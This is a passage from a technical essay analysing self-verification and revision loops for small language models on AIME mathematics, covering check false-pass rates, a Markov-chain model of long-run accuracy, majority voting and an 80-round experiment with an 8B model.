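| 0.6 | 37% | 37% | 63% | under 1% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 79% | 16% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 69% | under 1% | 31% |
| 0 | 100% | 37% | 0% | 63% |

A model with a perfect check solves fewer problems per run than one whose check passes 40% of wrong drafts. The perfect check rejects every wrong draft, so the model gets only nine revisions before the tenth failure ends the run. If each revision has a 5% chance of success, the model succeeds 37% of the time. A less accurate check sometimes passes a wrong draft once, which resets the failure count and allows more revisions. The perfect check is still better, because an abandoned run wastes only computation if the scaffold starts another, whereas accepting a wrong solution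 produces a wrong answer. But a limit of ten failures is far too low for a model that repairs one draft in twenty.

The measured false-pass rates fall on both sides of the threshold. The 8B Llama-based model's rate of 34% on MATH500 would be low enough for it to work reasonably well, but the 70B model's 87% would be too high. On the AIME, the 8B model rejected everything it checked, so it would abandon every run.

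### Five checks by one model

Five checks by the same model are not independent, so the average false-pass rate does not determine how many wrong drafts survive all five. With an average rate of 0.4, about 1% survive if every wrong draft has a 40% chance of passing each check. If half the wrong drafts pass each check 80% of the time and the other half never pass, about 16% survive. If 40% of wrong drafts contain an error the model never detects and the rest contain one it always detects, 40% survive and the last four checks add nothing.

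A loop makes this worse because it keeps revising drafts whose errors the check can detect and accepts the first one whose error it can't. Suppose each revision has a 5% chance of being correct, a 10% chance of containing an error the check can't detect, and an 85% chance of being wrong in a way the check always rejects. The average false-pass rate for revised drafts is then only about 0.1, and the independent model predicts that nearly every run ends correct if it isn't cut short. But only one in three does, because undetectable errors occur twice as often as correct solutions.

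Naik and colleagues found that running their best prompt 12 times on each proof and counting votes did worse than making 12 calls with varied prompts. They describe the repeated calls as highly correlated. With the mixed set of prompts, accepting a proof if at least 8 of 12 calls approved it raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench from 75.5% to 85.2%.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that repeated checks did help when they rejected a proof if any of several identical checks reported an error. Results kept improving as they added checks, while a majority vote over the same checks changed almost nothing. The two studies are consistent if the chance of detecting the error varies from one wrong proof to another. If a model detects a certain error one time in five, a majority vote over five checks will rarely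 reject the proof, but at least one of the checks will find the error about two times in three. An error the model never detects passes under either rule.

The drawback is more false alarms, and small models raise them for bad reasons. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed by hand 20 cases in which Qwen3-30B-A3B had rejected a proof that human graders marked correct. Eighteen of the objections were nonsense. Of 20 such objections from GPT-5, only 2 were nonsense, and 9 identified critical errors that the graders had missed. A small model's extra rejections therefore mostly send the revision call errors that don't exist.

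Five checking calls are worth fewer than five independent checks if their errors correlate. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) for the number of independent votes that k judges with average correlation φ are worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine different models on a task outside mathematics, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges with the same correlation would be worth about two. All nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, though fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set if their errors were independent. The errors of five calls to one model presumably correlate more strongly than those of nine different models, but nobody seems to have measured the correlation for a small model's checks of its own AIME solutions.

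### Can a loop do without a reliable check?

Liu and colleagues argue that a small model can check its own work if it revises its answer after every check, whatever the verdict. The AIME evidence supports this. Their loop solved three hard problems that the same model failed to solve with the five-pass rule, which stopped too early on two and accepted a wrong answer on the third.

Even when the loop ignores the verdict, the check still matters, because the revision call reads the report, and a report that names the error is more useful than one that approves the draft. Suppose revision succeeds 20% of the time after the check has caught the error and 4% of the time after a false pass. If the check passes 80% of wrong drafts, each round repairs a wrong draft about 7% of the time. If it passes only 40%, each round does so about 14% of the time. A loop can therefore work with a poor check, but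 it needs fewer rounds with a good one. False alarms can also lead the model to revise correct answers into wrong ones, as happened in the 2023 experiments.

A revision loop that gives no verdict on whether a draft is correct also needs another way to choose its final answer. Voting can work on the AIME but not for written proofs, where a model has to judge which draft is correct. If it accepts a wrong proof, the loop may submit it.

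## The probability of ending on a correct answer

A round of checking and revising can fix a wrong solution or spoil a correct one. Without an exit rule, the loop keeps doing both, and its accuracy settles at the level where the two effects balance. A short derivation gives that level and the number of rounds needed to reach it.

### Repairs against losses

Over many runs on a single problem, let b be the improvement probability, the chance that one round turns a wrong solution into a correct one. Let a be the degradation probability, the chance that one round turns a correct solution into a wrong one. Both probabilities already include the effect of the check's quality, because every revision follows a check.

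Write pₜ for the share of runs that hold a correct solution after t rounds, so that p₀ is the single-pass accuracy. The next round preserves a fraction 1 − a of the correct solutions and repairs a fraction b of the wrong ones:

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)pₜ + b(1 − pₜ).

The share stops changing when a round spoils as many solutions as it repairs. If L is the share at that point, then aL = b(1 − L), which gives the long-run accuracy

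L = b / (a + b).

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation leaves pₜ₊₁ − L = (1 − a − b)(pₜ − L). Each round multiplies the distance from L by the same factor, so after t rounds

pₜ = L + (1 − a − b)ᵗ(p₀ − L).

This process is a two-state Markov chain. It moves between correct and wrong with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state.

Suppose a model never solves a problem in one pass (p₀ = 0), and in each revision round it repairs a wrong draft 4% of the time and spoils a correct one 6% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.26 after 10 rounds and 0.39 after 40, and it levels off at 0.04/(0.04 + 0.06) = 0.40. From then on, about 40 of every 100 runs have the correct answer, and each round repairs 2.4 runs and spoils 2.4 on average. Individual runs keep changing, and one that reaches the correct answer keeps it for about 17 rounds on average before losing it.

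The long-run accuracy L depends only on the ratio of b to a, and how fast accuracy approaches L depends on their sum. If a and b were both ten times smaller, L would still be 0.40, but accuracy after 80 rounds would be only 0.22.

### When the loop lowers accuracy

The effect of single-pass accuracy shrinks toward zero as t grows, so a model that starts well loses its advantage. With the same a and b but a single-pass accuracy of 0.70, accuracy falls to 0.50 after 10 rounds and 0.40 after 40.

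*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the counts needed to see this in real models. In the study, 29 open models answered questions and then revised their answers once without outside feedback. The improvement probability was the same for a 70-billion-parameter model on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and an 8-billion-parameter model on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. The long-run accuracies are calculated from the counts, assuming that later rounds would behave like the first.

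| | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 89.3% | 17.4% |
| Improvement probability | 35.0% (122 of 349) | 35.0% (381 of 1,089) |
| Degradation probability | 5.4% (159 of 2,921) | 19.1% (44 of 230) |
| Accuracy after one round | 88.2% | 43.0% |
| Long-run accuracy by the formula | 86.5% | 64.6% |

The 70B model was over six times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one, yet its score fell by a point. The 8B model spoiled its correct answers far more often but gained 25.5 points, because it had few correct answers to lose. Its score before revision was unusually low for this model. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task.

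Revision breaks even when p₀ = L, or equivalently when b/a = p₀/(1 − p₀). A model that starts at 50% gains if b is larger than a. A model that already scores 94% on the AIME 2026, as the best small ones do, gains only if b is more than about 15.7 times a.

### Gain, majority and certainty

A loop can be called successful in three senses, and each has its own condition:

| Outcome after many rounds | Condition |
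|---|---|
| More accurate than a single pass | p₀ < L |
| More than half of the runs correct | b > a |
| Every run correct | a = 0 and b > 0 |

A loop can meet either of the first two conditions without the other. The model that went from 0 to 0.40 improved a lot but never reached a majority. Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy even though it had a majority throughout.

Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that a loop is guaranteed to converge to a correct solution "as long as the probability of improvement marginally exceeds that of degradation". Their derivation supports a weaker claim. If the probability of improvement is b = 0.051 and the probability of degradation is a = 0.049, the long-run accuracy is 0.51, and a single run is wrong 49% of the time however long it continues. A run is guaranteed to converge to a correct solution only if a = 0.

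A majority vote over parallel runs can close the gap, but the number of runs it needs depends on how often the wrong runs agree. In the worst case, they all give the same answer. At a long-run accuracy of 0.51, a vote over 64 runs is then little better than a coin toss, and 95% reliability takes nearly 7,000 runs. If the wrong answers differ from one another, a few dozen runs are enough, and b doesn't have to exceed a. Liu and colleagues make the same point, and on three of the five hard AIME problems that their loop solved by vote, fewer than half of the late solutions were correct.

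If b is above zero, every run eventually reaches a correct solution, though it may not keep it. With b = 0.04, about 96% of runs have produced one at some point in the first 80 rounds, but with a = 0.06 only 40% have one at round 80. A perfect check would stop the run at the first correct solution, which would otherwise go back for revision like any other draft. With such a check, a = 0 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − b)ᵗ(1 − p₀), the chance of at least one success in the first pass and t further tries.

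### Predicting later rounds from the first

The formula needs only p₀, a and b, all of which can be estimated from a single round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested eight models, five of them open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on eight datasets that included GSM8K, BoolQ, programming tasks and general-knowledge questions. They ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset. The revision prompt repeated the question, and the model saw only its latest answer. They sampled five responses per question and averaged the results.

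The predicted curves lie close to the measured ones in the team's plots, but the paper gives no figure for the error. The formula's inputs come from the first round, so the match there is automatic and only rounds two to five test the prediction. In more direct tests of the formula, the team set Llama3-8B's share of correct first answers to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, and accuracy moved to the same final level each time. When the team used an answer key to stop a run at the first correct answer, accuracy climbed towards 100%. With the prompt "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell round by round to the predicted level.

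Yang and colleagues call L an upper bound, which is accurate only for a loop that starts below it. They write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning correction without outside feedback, because the bounds they measured were not very high. That conclusion applies to a given model, prompt and task, since a better prompt or further training changes a and b and therefore L. They suggest trying several prompts and keeping the one with the highest L. None of their datasets involves competition mathematics, and they list multi-step reasoning among the things they did not test.

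He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*. They asked models multiple-choice mathematics questions and then prompted them nine more times to "Think again". They estimated a and b from 80% of the questions and used these values to simulate accuracy on the remaining 20%. At the tenth turn, the simulated accuracy was off by 0.38 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

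Their long-run figures are less reliable. Under the prompt "Are you sure?", the formula puts Gemini's long-run accuracy at 25.8%, down from 41.4% on the first turn, but the lowest accuracy the team measured in ten turns was 36.4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by about 2 points from a start near 10%. He et al. suspect that this came from random switching. A model that guessed at random among five options each time would average 20%, which looks like progress if it started at 10%. The AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so random switching can't produce a noticeable gain there.

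### Deciding when to skip or stop

If the formula is right, a scaffold can use it to avoid wasted rounds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, derived two rules for this. The skip rule keeps the first answer when the model's estimated chance of solving the problem in one pass is at least L plus a small margin for errors in the theory. The stopping rule sets a target accuracy τ and ends the loop at the first round where the formula reaches it. For a target between p₀ and L, that is the smallest whole number t with

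t ≥ log((L − τ)/(L − p₀)) / log(1 − a − b).

In the example with a long-run accuracy of 0.40, reaching a target of 0.35 takes 20 rounds, and no number of rounds is enough to reach 0.45.

To apply the rules, a program has to estimate p₀ for a problem whose answer it doesn't know. In the main version, a small neural network, trained on 60 sampled answers per training question, predicts p₀ from the language model's internal values for the question. A separate 7B model, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained to score mathematical reasoning, then gives each new answer a score from 0 to 1. The program averages these scores with the prediction, which has the weight of ten scored answers. Predicting a and b for each question in the same way gave results that were too unstable, so the program uses averages for the whole dataset. A second version needs no training and starts from an estimate of 0.9 for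 every question. A third uses only the skip rule.

The team tested the method with at most 8, 16, 32 or 64 rounds or samples. The table shows AIME accuracies (percent) at the maximum of 64. The plain loop rethinks its previous answer every time, and the "best-scored sample" is the solution that the 7B scorer ranked highest among 64 independent ones. The MarkovScale column is for the main version.

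| Model | AIME | Single pass | Plain loop | Majority vote | Best-scored sample | MarkovScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2024 | 53.3 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2025 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2024 | 43.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 76.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2025 | 13.3 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 2024 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
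| QwQ-32B | 2025 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 76.7 |

MarkovScale beat the plain loop in every row, by one to six problems out of 30, but the two rules can't account for all of the gain. With the 8B model on AMC 2023, an easier American contest, the plain loop and the version of MarkovScale without training used exactly the same number of tokens, 266,692, so the rules skipped nothing and stopped nothing early. Yet accuracy was 92.5% with MarkovScale and 82.5% with the plain loop. On MATH500, both used 171,565 tokens, and the accuracies were 93.2% and 88.2%. The extra correct answers must come from choosing differently among the drafts, probably because of the 7B scorer. If so, much of MarkovScale's advantage comes from an outside check, which a loop that runs on one small model doesn't have.

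The rules saved computation in other cases. For the 7B model on AIME 2024, the main version used 481,952 tokens per problem against 625,850 for the plain loop, though a single pass took 9,884. On MATH500, raising the target from 0.93 to 0.98 improved accuracy from 94.2% to 95.6% but quadrupled the tokens. The best target differed between benchmarks, and the reported results for the 7B model at 64 rounds match the best setting on each one, so the team apparently tuned the target on the test problems. The paper also reports two different results for the same model at 8 rounds on AIME 2024, 70.0% in one table and 63.3% in another.

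To test the theory itself, Wang and colleagues compared the predicted L with the accuracy at which the plain loop settled for the 7B model on five benchmarks. The average error was 2.88 points. The error was at most 0.1 points on three benchmarks, so it must have averaged about 7 points on the other two.

Even the near-perfect matches may mean little. If a and b are estimated from a long run with about as many changes from correct to wrong as from wrong to correct, b/(a + b) approximately equals the run's average accuracy by arithmetic, whatever process produced the answers. The team's definitions of its bounds suggest that it counted changes in the same runs it was trying to predict.

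Zhang trained classifiers to decide from each first answer whether to revise it, also with mixed results. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the classifier prevented the entire gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't rule out that the test questions were used in tuning.

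### Why the improvement rate appears to fall

The derivation was for a single problem, but researchers usually estimate a and b over a whole dataset. This matters because the problems still unsolved after a few rounds are not a representative sample of the original problems.

In a simplified example, an easy problem has an improvement probability of 50% and a hard one has 2%. Each gets 1,000 runs that start from a wrong draft, and revision never makes a correct solution wrong.

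| Round | Wrong runs, easy problem | Wrong runs, hard problem | Repaired this round | Pooled improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 520 | 26% |
| 2 | 500 | 980 | 270 | 18% |
| 3 | 250 | 960 | 144 | 12% |
| 5 | 63 | 922 | 50 | 5% |
| 10 | 2 | 834 | 18 | 2% |

The pooled rate drops from 26% to 2%, although neither problem's rate changes, because the easy runs leave the pool quickly and the hard ones remain. Extrapolating from the first round would give 95% of all runs correct after ten rounds. The true figure is 59%, because nearly all the easy runs but only 18% of the hard ones are correct by then. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates over several rounds for Llama3-8B, so the distortion was probably small on their data, but the AIME mixes problems that a model almost always solves with others that it almost never does.

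The same effect is well documented for independent attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attempts by small models at 128 problems from MATH. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if the success rate is constant. The average of this chance over all problems fell much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates accounted for most of the remaining failures.

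Falling curves are hard to interpret. In *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025), models repeatedly tried to fix programs that had failed. The share of remaining problems that each attempt solved decayed exponentially. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from the third attempt on, while a 7B model kept gaining until the fifth. The paper attributes the decay to a shortage of solvable problems among those left. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) attributes the same kind of curve to a loss of effectiveness and recommends starting over once that loss begins. Both explanations fit a curve pooled across problems. Telling them apart requires running the same problem many times and estimating a separate improvement rate for each round.

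Counts of spoiled answers can be misread in a similar way. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that later rounds of open-ended answering brought more changes from correct to wrong, and attributes this to the model drifting away from the question. But if accuracy has risen, there are more correct answers to spoil, so the number of spoiled answers grows even when *a* stays constant.

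Some decay is probably real. In *RefineBench* (2025), which scores how well models improve their answers over several turns, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn, checked its own work much less, and produced worse revisions. A model that reasons and checks less in later rounds has a lower b in those rounds. A scaffold that starts every call from a short prompt may avoid this, though including a polished draft in the prompt could also lead to short replies.

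### Memory and different kinds of wrong answer

If each call sees only the problem and the latest draft, the next draft doesn't depend directly on earlier ones. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that such repeated calls form a Markov chain over texts, provided that the model, prompt and sampling settings stay fixed. The two-state model also assumes that the chance of the next draft being correct depends only on whether the current one is, so every wrong draft has the same chance of becoming correct.

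Wrong drafts differ a great deal in practice. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of university-level materials science, five models revised their own answers. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56.1% were the same answer again and 28.1% were a new wrong answer. A draft with a slip in the last line may be easy to fix, whereas one built on a tempting false assumption may come back unchanged every time. Among runs on the same problem, one that has been wrong for 20 rounds is then more likely to be stuck on the second kind of draft, and less likely to recover, than one that has just gone wrong.

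Despite this objection, repairs still balance losses once a loop has settled, so L = b/(a + b) holds exactly if a and b are the average rates at that stage. But the rates in the first round may be quite different, and so may the path accuracy takes before the loop settles. By the time someone can measure the settled rates, they can also measure the long-run accuracy directly.

Loops that pass on old drafts break the assumption. In an experiment in *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro received one correct solution to an AIME 2025 problem together with up to 12 wrong ones. Its accuracy declined as the number of wrong solutions grew. The experiment covered only two problems and used a large model, but it suggests that in a loop such as Self-Refine, which supplies every earlier draft, b depends on how many failed drafts are in the prompt.

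Correct solutions also differ in quality, but the AIME marks only the final number, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess count as the same state. One revision in the pentagon problem reached the correct answer, 60, while describing the minimum it relied on as unattainable. The next check is more likely to reject such a draft than one with a complete argument, so the correct answer is more likely to be lost. Olympiad proofs are graded from 0 to 7, so someone has to choose which scores count as correct. The two states also don't record which wrong answer a run holds, which can decide a vote.

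Measurement is hardest on the problems where a loop would be most useful. Suppose a scaffold starts 64 runs on a problem, every first draft is wrong, and the true improvement probability is 4%. One round repairs two or three drafts on average, and 7% of the time it repairs none. The round gives no estimate of the degradation probability, because no draft was correct to begin with. An experimenter can insert a correct solution by hand, as Yang and colleagues did in some tests, but the model may be more or less likely to spoil a person's solution than one of its own. For such problems, the only dependable way to learn the long-run accuracy is to run the loop for many rounds.

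## An 8B model run for 80 rounds on the AIME

In October 2025, Liu and colleagues published the most thorough test so far of a revision loop on a small model. They used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model the team describes as having 600 billion parameters. They tested it on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. For each problem, the scaffold made 64 independent runs of 80 rounds each, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per call.

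### Results on all 60 problems

Average accuracy over the 64 runs rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on AIME 2024 and from 74.4% to 83.4% on AIME 2025. A majority vote over single-pass answers missed four problems from 2024 and five from 2025. A majority vote over the loop's answers solved two of those four and three of those five. If it also kept the 51 problems that the single-pass vote had solved, the 8B model got 28 of 30 on each exam, or 93.3%.

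That vote beat the teacher's single-pass accuracy, which DeepSeek had measured as an average over 16 passes. This comparison favors the small model because it sets a vote over hundreds of answers against an average. When Liu and colleagues compared the two models' averages, the 8B model was still slightly behind its teacher after 80 rounds.

Less than half of the gain in average accuracy came from the nine hard problems. On the other 51, accuracy rose from about 92% to about 97%, so the rounds corrected more drafts than they made wrong, even though the loop sent every correct draft back for revision. But a vote over single passes already got all 51 right, so for anyone who can run enough passes to vote, the loop helps only on the hard problems.

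### The nine problems that voting had missed

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The late-round column pools the last ten rounds of all 64 runs, or 640 solutions per problem, and the vote is over the same 640 solutions.

| Exam | Problem | Single pass | Late rounds | Vote after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Side length of a hexagon | 18.1 | 80.2 | right |
| 2024 | Inradius of a triangle, from rows of tangent circles | 6.3 | 65.3 | right |
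| 2024 | Rectangles inside a regular 12-gon | 0.6 | 0.2 | wrong |
| 2024 | Intersections of two zigzag graphs | 0.0 | 0.0 | wrong |
| 2025 | 2025th term of a sequence of fractions | 7.5 | 40.2 | right |
| 2025 | Expected number of regions in a divided disk | 7.5 | 20.0 | right |
| 2025 | Three values of *k* for which a function has two minima | 3.8 | 6.3 | wrong |
| 2025 | Triples whose cubes sum to a multiple of 3⁷ | 0.6 | 0.0 | wrong |
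| 2025 | Least sum of distances in a pentagon | 0.0 | 25.2 | right |

Average accuracy on the nine problems rose from 4.9% to 26.4%. The pentagon problem is the most striking case because the baseline had not solved it in any of the 128 single passes the team counted.

Accuracy on the 12-gon and the cubes was lower after the loop than before, but the baseline for each contained a single correct pass, so the drop could easily be chance. The more informative result is that 64 runs of 80 rounds did no better than that on three of the nine problems, where neither the check nor the revision supplied what the model lacked.

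Accuracy levelled off at different speeds on different problems. On the two solved 2024 problems it rose quickly and stayed high. On the sequence and disk problems it levelled off early, with most runs still wrong. A fifth of the late answers to the disk problem were right, so a round must have been about four times as likely to spoil a correct draft as to repair a wrong one. Accuracy on the pentagon problem rose slowly throughout. On most of the five solved problems, the vote was correct within about ten rounds, long before average accuracy stopped rising.

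With Huang and Yang's exit rule, the same model solved only two of the nine problems. If the team's plots list the problems in the same order as its table, those two were the hexagon and the sequence. Runs on the circles and the pentagon stopped too soon, while runs on the disk ended with wrong answers accepted. Early stopping also used fewer calls, since an abandoned run can take as few as 21, and the team doesn't mention using the saved calls for new runs. The result is good evidence that the exit rule cuts runs short on this model, but weaker evidence that the loop makes better use of each call.

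### Winning a vote with a fifth of the answers

The vote chose the correct answer to the disk problem, where 20% of the late answers were correct, and to the pentagon problem, where 25% were. To win, the correct answer needs only more votes than any single wrong answer.

The correct answer to the disk problem is 204. Suppose that 64 independent runs each end on 204 with probability 20%. On average, about 13 of them will be correct, and what happens next depends on how the other 51 answers are distributed. In the first case below, the wrong answers are spread evenly over 16 different numbers. In the second, 30% of all runs make the same mistake and the other wrong answers are scattered.

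| | Scattered wrong answers | One popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average votes for 204 | 13 | 13 |
| Votes for the most common wrong answer | usually 6 or 7 | 19 on average |
| Chance that 204 wins | over 90% | about 11% |

More runs help in the first case and hurt in the second.

The general result comes from a political theory paper, *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001). It proves that if each independent voter is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, the chance that the correct option gets the most votes approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. The larger the lead, the fewer voters are needed. If each voter has a 35% chance of picking the correct option, 20% for one rival and 15% for each of three others, the correct option wins 88% of the time with 51 voters and 97% with 101. If the chances are 21% for the correct option and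 20%, 20%, 20% and 19% for its rivals, it wins only 21% of the time with 51 voters and 31% with 301.

On the disk problem, the correct answer lost the vote with a 7.5% share and won it with 20% of the late solutions, so no wrong answer can have had a larger share of the late solutions. On the problem about *k*, 40 of the 640 solutions were correct and the vote still failed, so some wrong answer must have appeared at least 40 times.

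The 640 votes carry much less information than 640 independent ones. Each run contributed ten consecutive rounds, and a run that gives an answer in round 71 will often give the same one in round 80. The effective number of independent votes is probably closer to 64. With 64 votes, a measured share of 20% has a standard error of about five points, so a repeat of the experiment could well get the disk problem wrong.

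Close votes like this one can also end in a tie. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined public data in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models answered each question 50 times per vote. On the AIME, 7.5% of the votes had a tie for first place, compared with 0.8% on a multiple-choice science test. The team also ran votes with five open models of 9 to 122 billion parameters and examined the votes that produced a wrong answer. A simulation based only on which wrong answers the model tended to give on each question, estimated from other votes on that question, reproduced practically all of the agreement in these votes. Repeating a vote would therefore tend to produce the same wrong answer.

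The tally alone doesn't show which kind of problem the scaffold has been given. Bahuguna tried using agreement between passes to decide how many votes to count on each question, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of what it was when always counting 64.

A scaffold could instead give more weight to answers in which the model has more confidence. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with two possible answers, where the model is right 60% of the time. A plain vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, but fewer than 10 are enough if each correct answer counts double. Real confidence scores were much less reliable. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the best score favoured the right one in 62.3% of pairs, and a plain yes-or-no verdict did so in 52.2%, compared with 50% by chance.

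In Liu and colleagues' method, each check ends with a verdict of 1 or 0 on the draft, but the vote ignores it. The verdict follows a long chain of thought, so it may be better than the quick judgments in the confidence study, but the team doesn't test a vote weighted by these verdicts.

Two models may also tend to make different mistakes. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated how well models would do on AIME 2025 with an unlimited number of votes. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 reached 73.0%, so extra passes would not correct its answers on about eight problems. GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, reached 90.0%. A weighted vote over both reached 93.3%, one problem more than GPT-OSS-20B alone.

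### From 62 to 60 on the pentagon

The pentagon *ABCDE* has *AB* = 14, *BC* = 7, *CD* = 24, *DE* = 13 and *EA* = 26, with angles of 60° at *B* and *E*. The smallest possible sum of distances from a point *X* to the corners has the form *m* + *n*√*p*, and the answer is *m* + *n* + *p*.

A correct solution splits the sum into *BX* + *EX* and *AX* + *CX* + *DX*. The first part is at least 38, the length of *BE*, with equality only when *X* is on that segment. The second is at least 19√3, with equality only at the Fermat point of triangle *ACD*, where the segments to the corners meet at 120°. The total is therefore at least 38 + 19√3. To show that some point reaches this value, a solver has to prove that the Fermat point lies on *BE*.

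At the Fermat point *F*, angle *AFC* is 120°. Angle *ABC* is 60°, so *A*, *B*, *C* and *F* lie on one circle. Angle *AFB* therefore equals angle *ACB*, which is 90° because 7² + (7√3)² = 14². By the same argument on the other side, angle *AFE* is also 90°, so *B*, *F* and *E* lie on a straight line.

The traces that Liu and colleagues published never include this step. The numerical search that refuted the midpoint draft and its answer of 62 found the smaller sum, about 70.913, roughly a third of the way from *B* to *E*, very close to the true point. In its revision, the model then gives the answer 60 and writes only that the minimum is "achieved at a point on BE", without naming the point or explaining why the value is exact.

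The other published revision is worse because it gives 60 as the minimum while describing that bound as unattainable. If the bound were unattainable, the minimum would be larger than 60. The bound is in fact attainable, so the answer is correct despite the false remark and the invalid inference.

The form of the answer may have helped. Given the value 70.913 and 38 as one part of the sum, a model can subtract 38, divide by √3 and get 19.002. Rounding to 19 gives the answer without proof. The published traces omit the chain of thought, so they do not show whether the model did this.

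Both revisions earn full credit, so the 25.2% for the pentagon measures how often a run arrives at 60, and some unknown part of it rests on arguments that a proof grader would reject. Answer-only scoring also makes the improvement probability look higher than it would be for complete solutions. This does no harm to someone who needs only the number, and the check in this trace usefully found a counterexample to the draft. But the pentagon result doesn't show that the model learned to solve the problem during the run.

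### The cost of 80 rounds

The team reports about 10 million reasoning tokens for a full run. That is also the most its calls could produce, so the figure looks like an upper limit rather than a measured count. The table applies the same limit to each setup.

| Setup, per problem | Calls | Most tokens it could use |
|---|---|---|
| 128 single passes | 128 | 8 million |
| One run, 80 rounds | 161 | 10 million |
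| 64 runs, 10 rounds | 1,344 | 86 million |
| 64 runs, 80 rounds | 10,304 | 659 million |

The full experiment made about 80 times as many calls per problem as the baseline, for a total of more than 600,000 calls over the 60 problems. Most of the solved problems, though not the pentagon problem, had correct answers within about ten rounds, so a shorter loop would have produced most of the benefit with roughly an eighth of the calls. The team didn't run a baseline of 10,304 single passes per problem, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from revising and how much from the extra computation.

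The loop is also slow because each call can start only after the previous one finishes, whereas 128 single passes can run at the same time. At 100 tokens per second, a run in which every call used its full token limit would take about 29 hours.

### One model and sixty problems

The main experiment covers one model, and its most interesting results come from nine problems, so one more or one fewer success could noticeably change the results. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), which tests models of similar size, estimates that a score on 59 AIME problems is uncertain by 13 to 16 points either way. The gain from the loop is more certain because it compares results on the same problems, but it may not carry over to others. Liu and colleagues picked the nine because the baseline vote had failed on them. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, and a fresh vote over single passes might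 have corrected them. That is plausible for the hexagon problem, which has a single-pass accuracy of 18%, but hardly possible for the pentagon problem.

The model may have seen some of the problems in training. It dates from May 2025, three months after the newer exam. Its single-pass accuracy was 8.4 points higher on the 2024 problems than on the 2025 ones, and other models show the same pattern. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) lists gaps of 7.4 to 18.0 points for five of them, including 9.8 for DeepSeek-R1, and attributes the gaps to memorized patterns, arguing that the two exams are equally difficult. Exams at the same level still vary from year to year, so some of the gap could be because the 2025 exam was harder. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) used AIME problems going back to 1983 and found that every model it tested did substantially worse on the 2025 exam.

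Contamination would raise the baseline score as well as the loop's, so it doesn't explain the gain by itself. A model that has partly memorized an answer might still settle on it without a valid argument, as the pentagon revisions did. But none of the baseline passes produced 60, which suggests the model had little memory of it.

### Later tests on other models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full 80-round experiment, but *Population-Evolve* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) ran a 32-round version two months later. It used nearly the same prompts on the same 8B model and two others. The test problems came from AIME 2025 and the 2024 and 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournaments (HMMT), with 60 problems from HMMT. The loop column shows the average over 16 runs, and all figures are percentages.

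| Model | Test | Single pass | Vote over 64 passes | Loop, 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | HMMT | 53.6 | 65.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | AIME 2025 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
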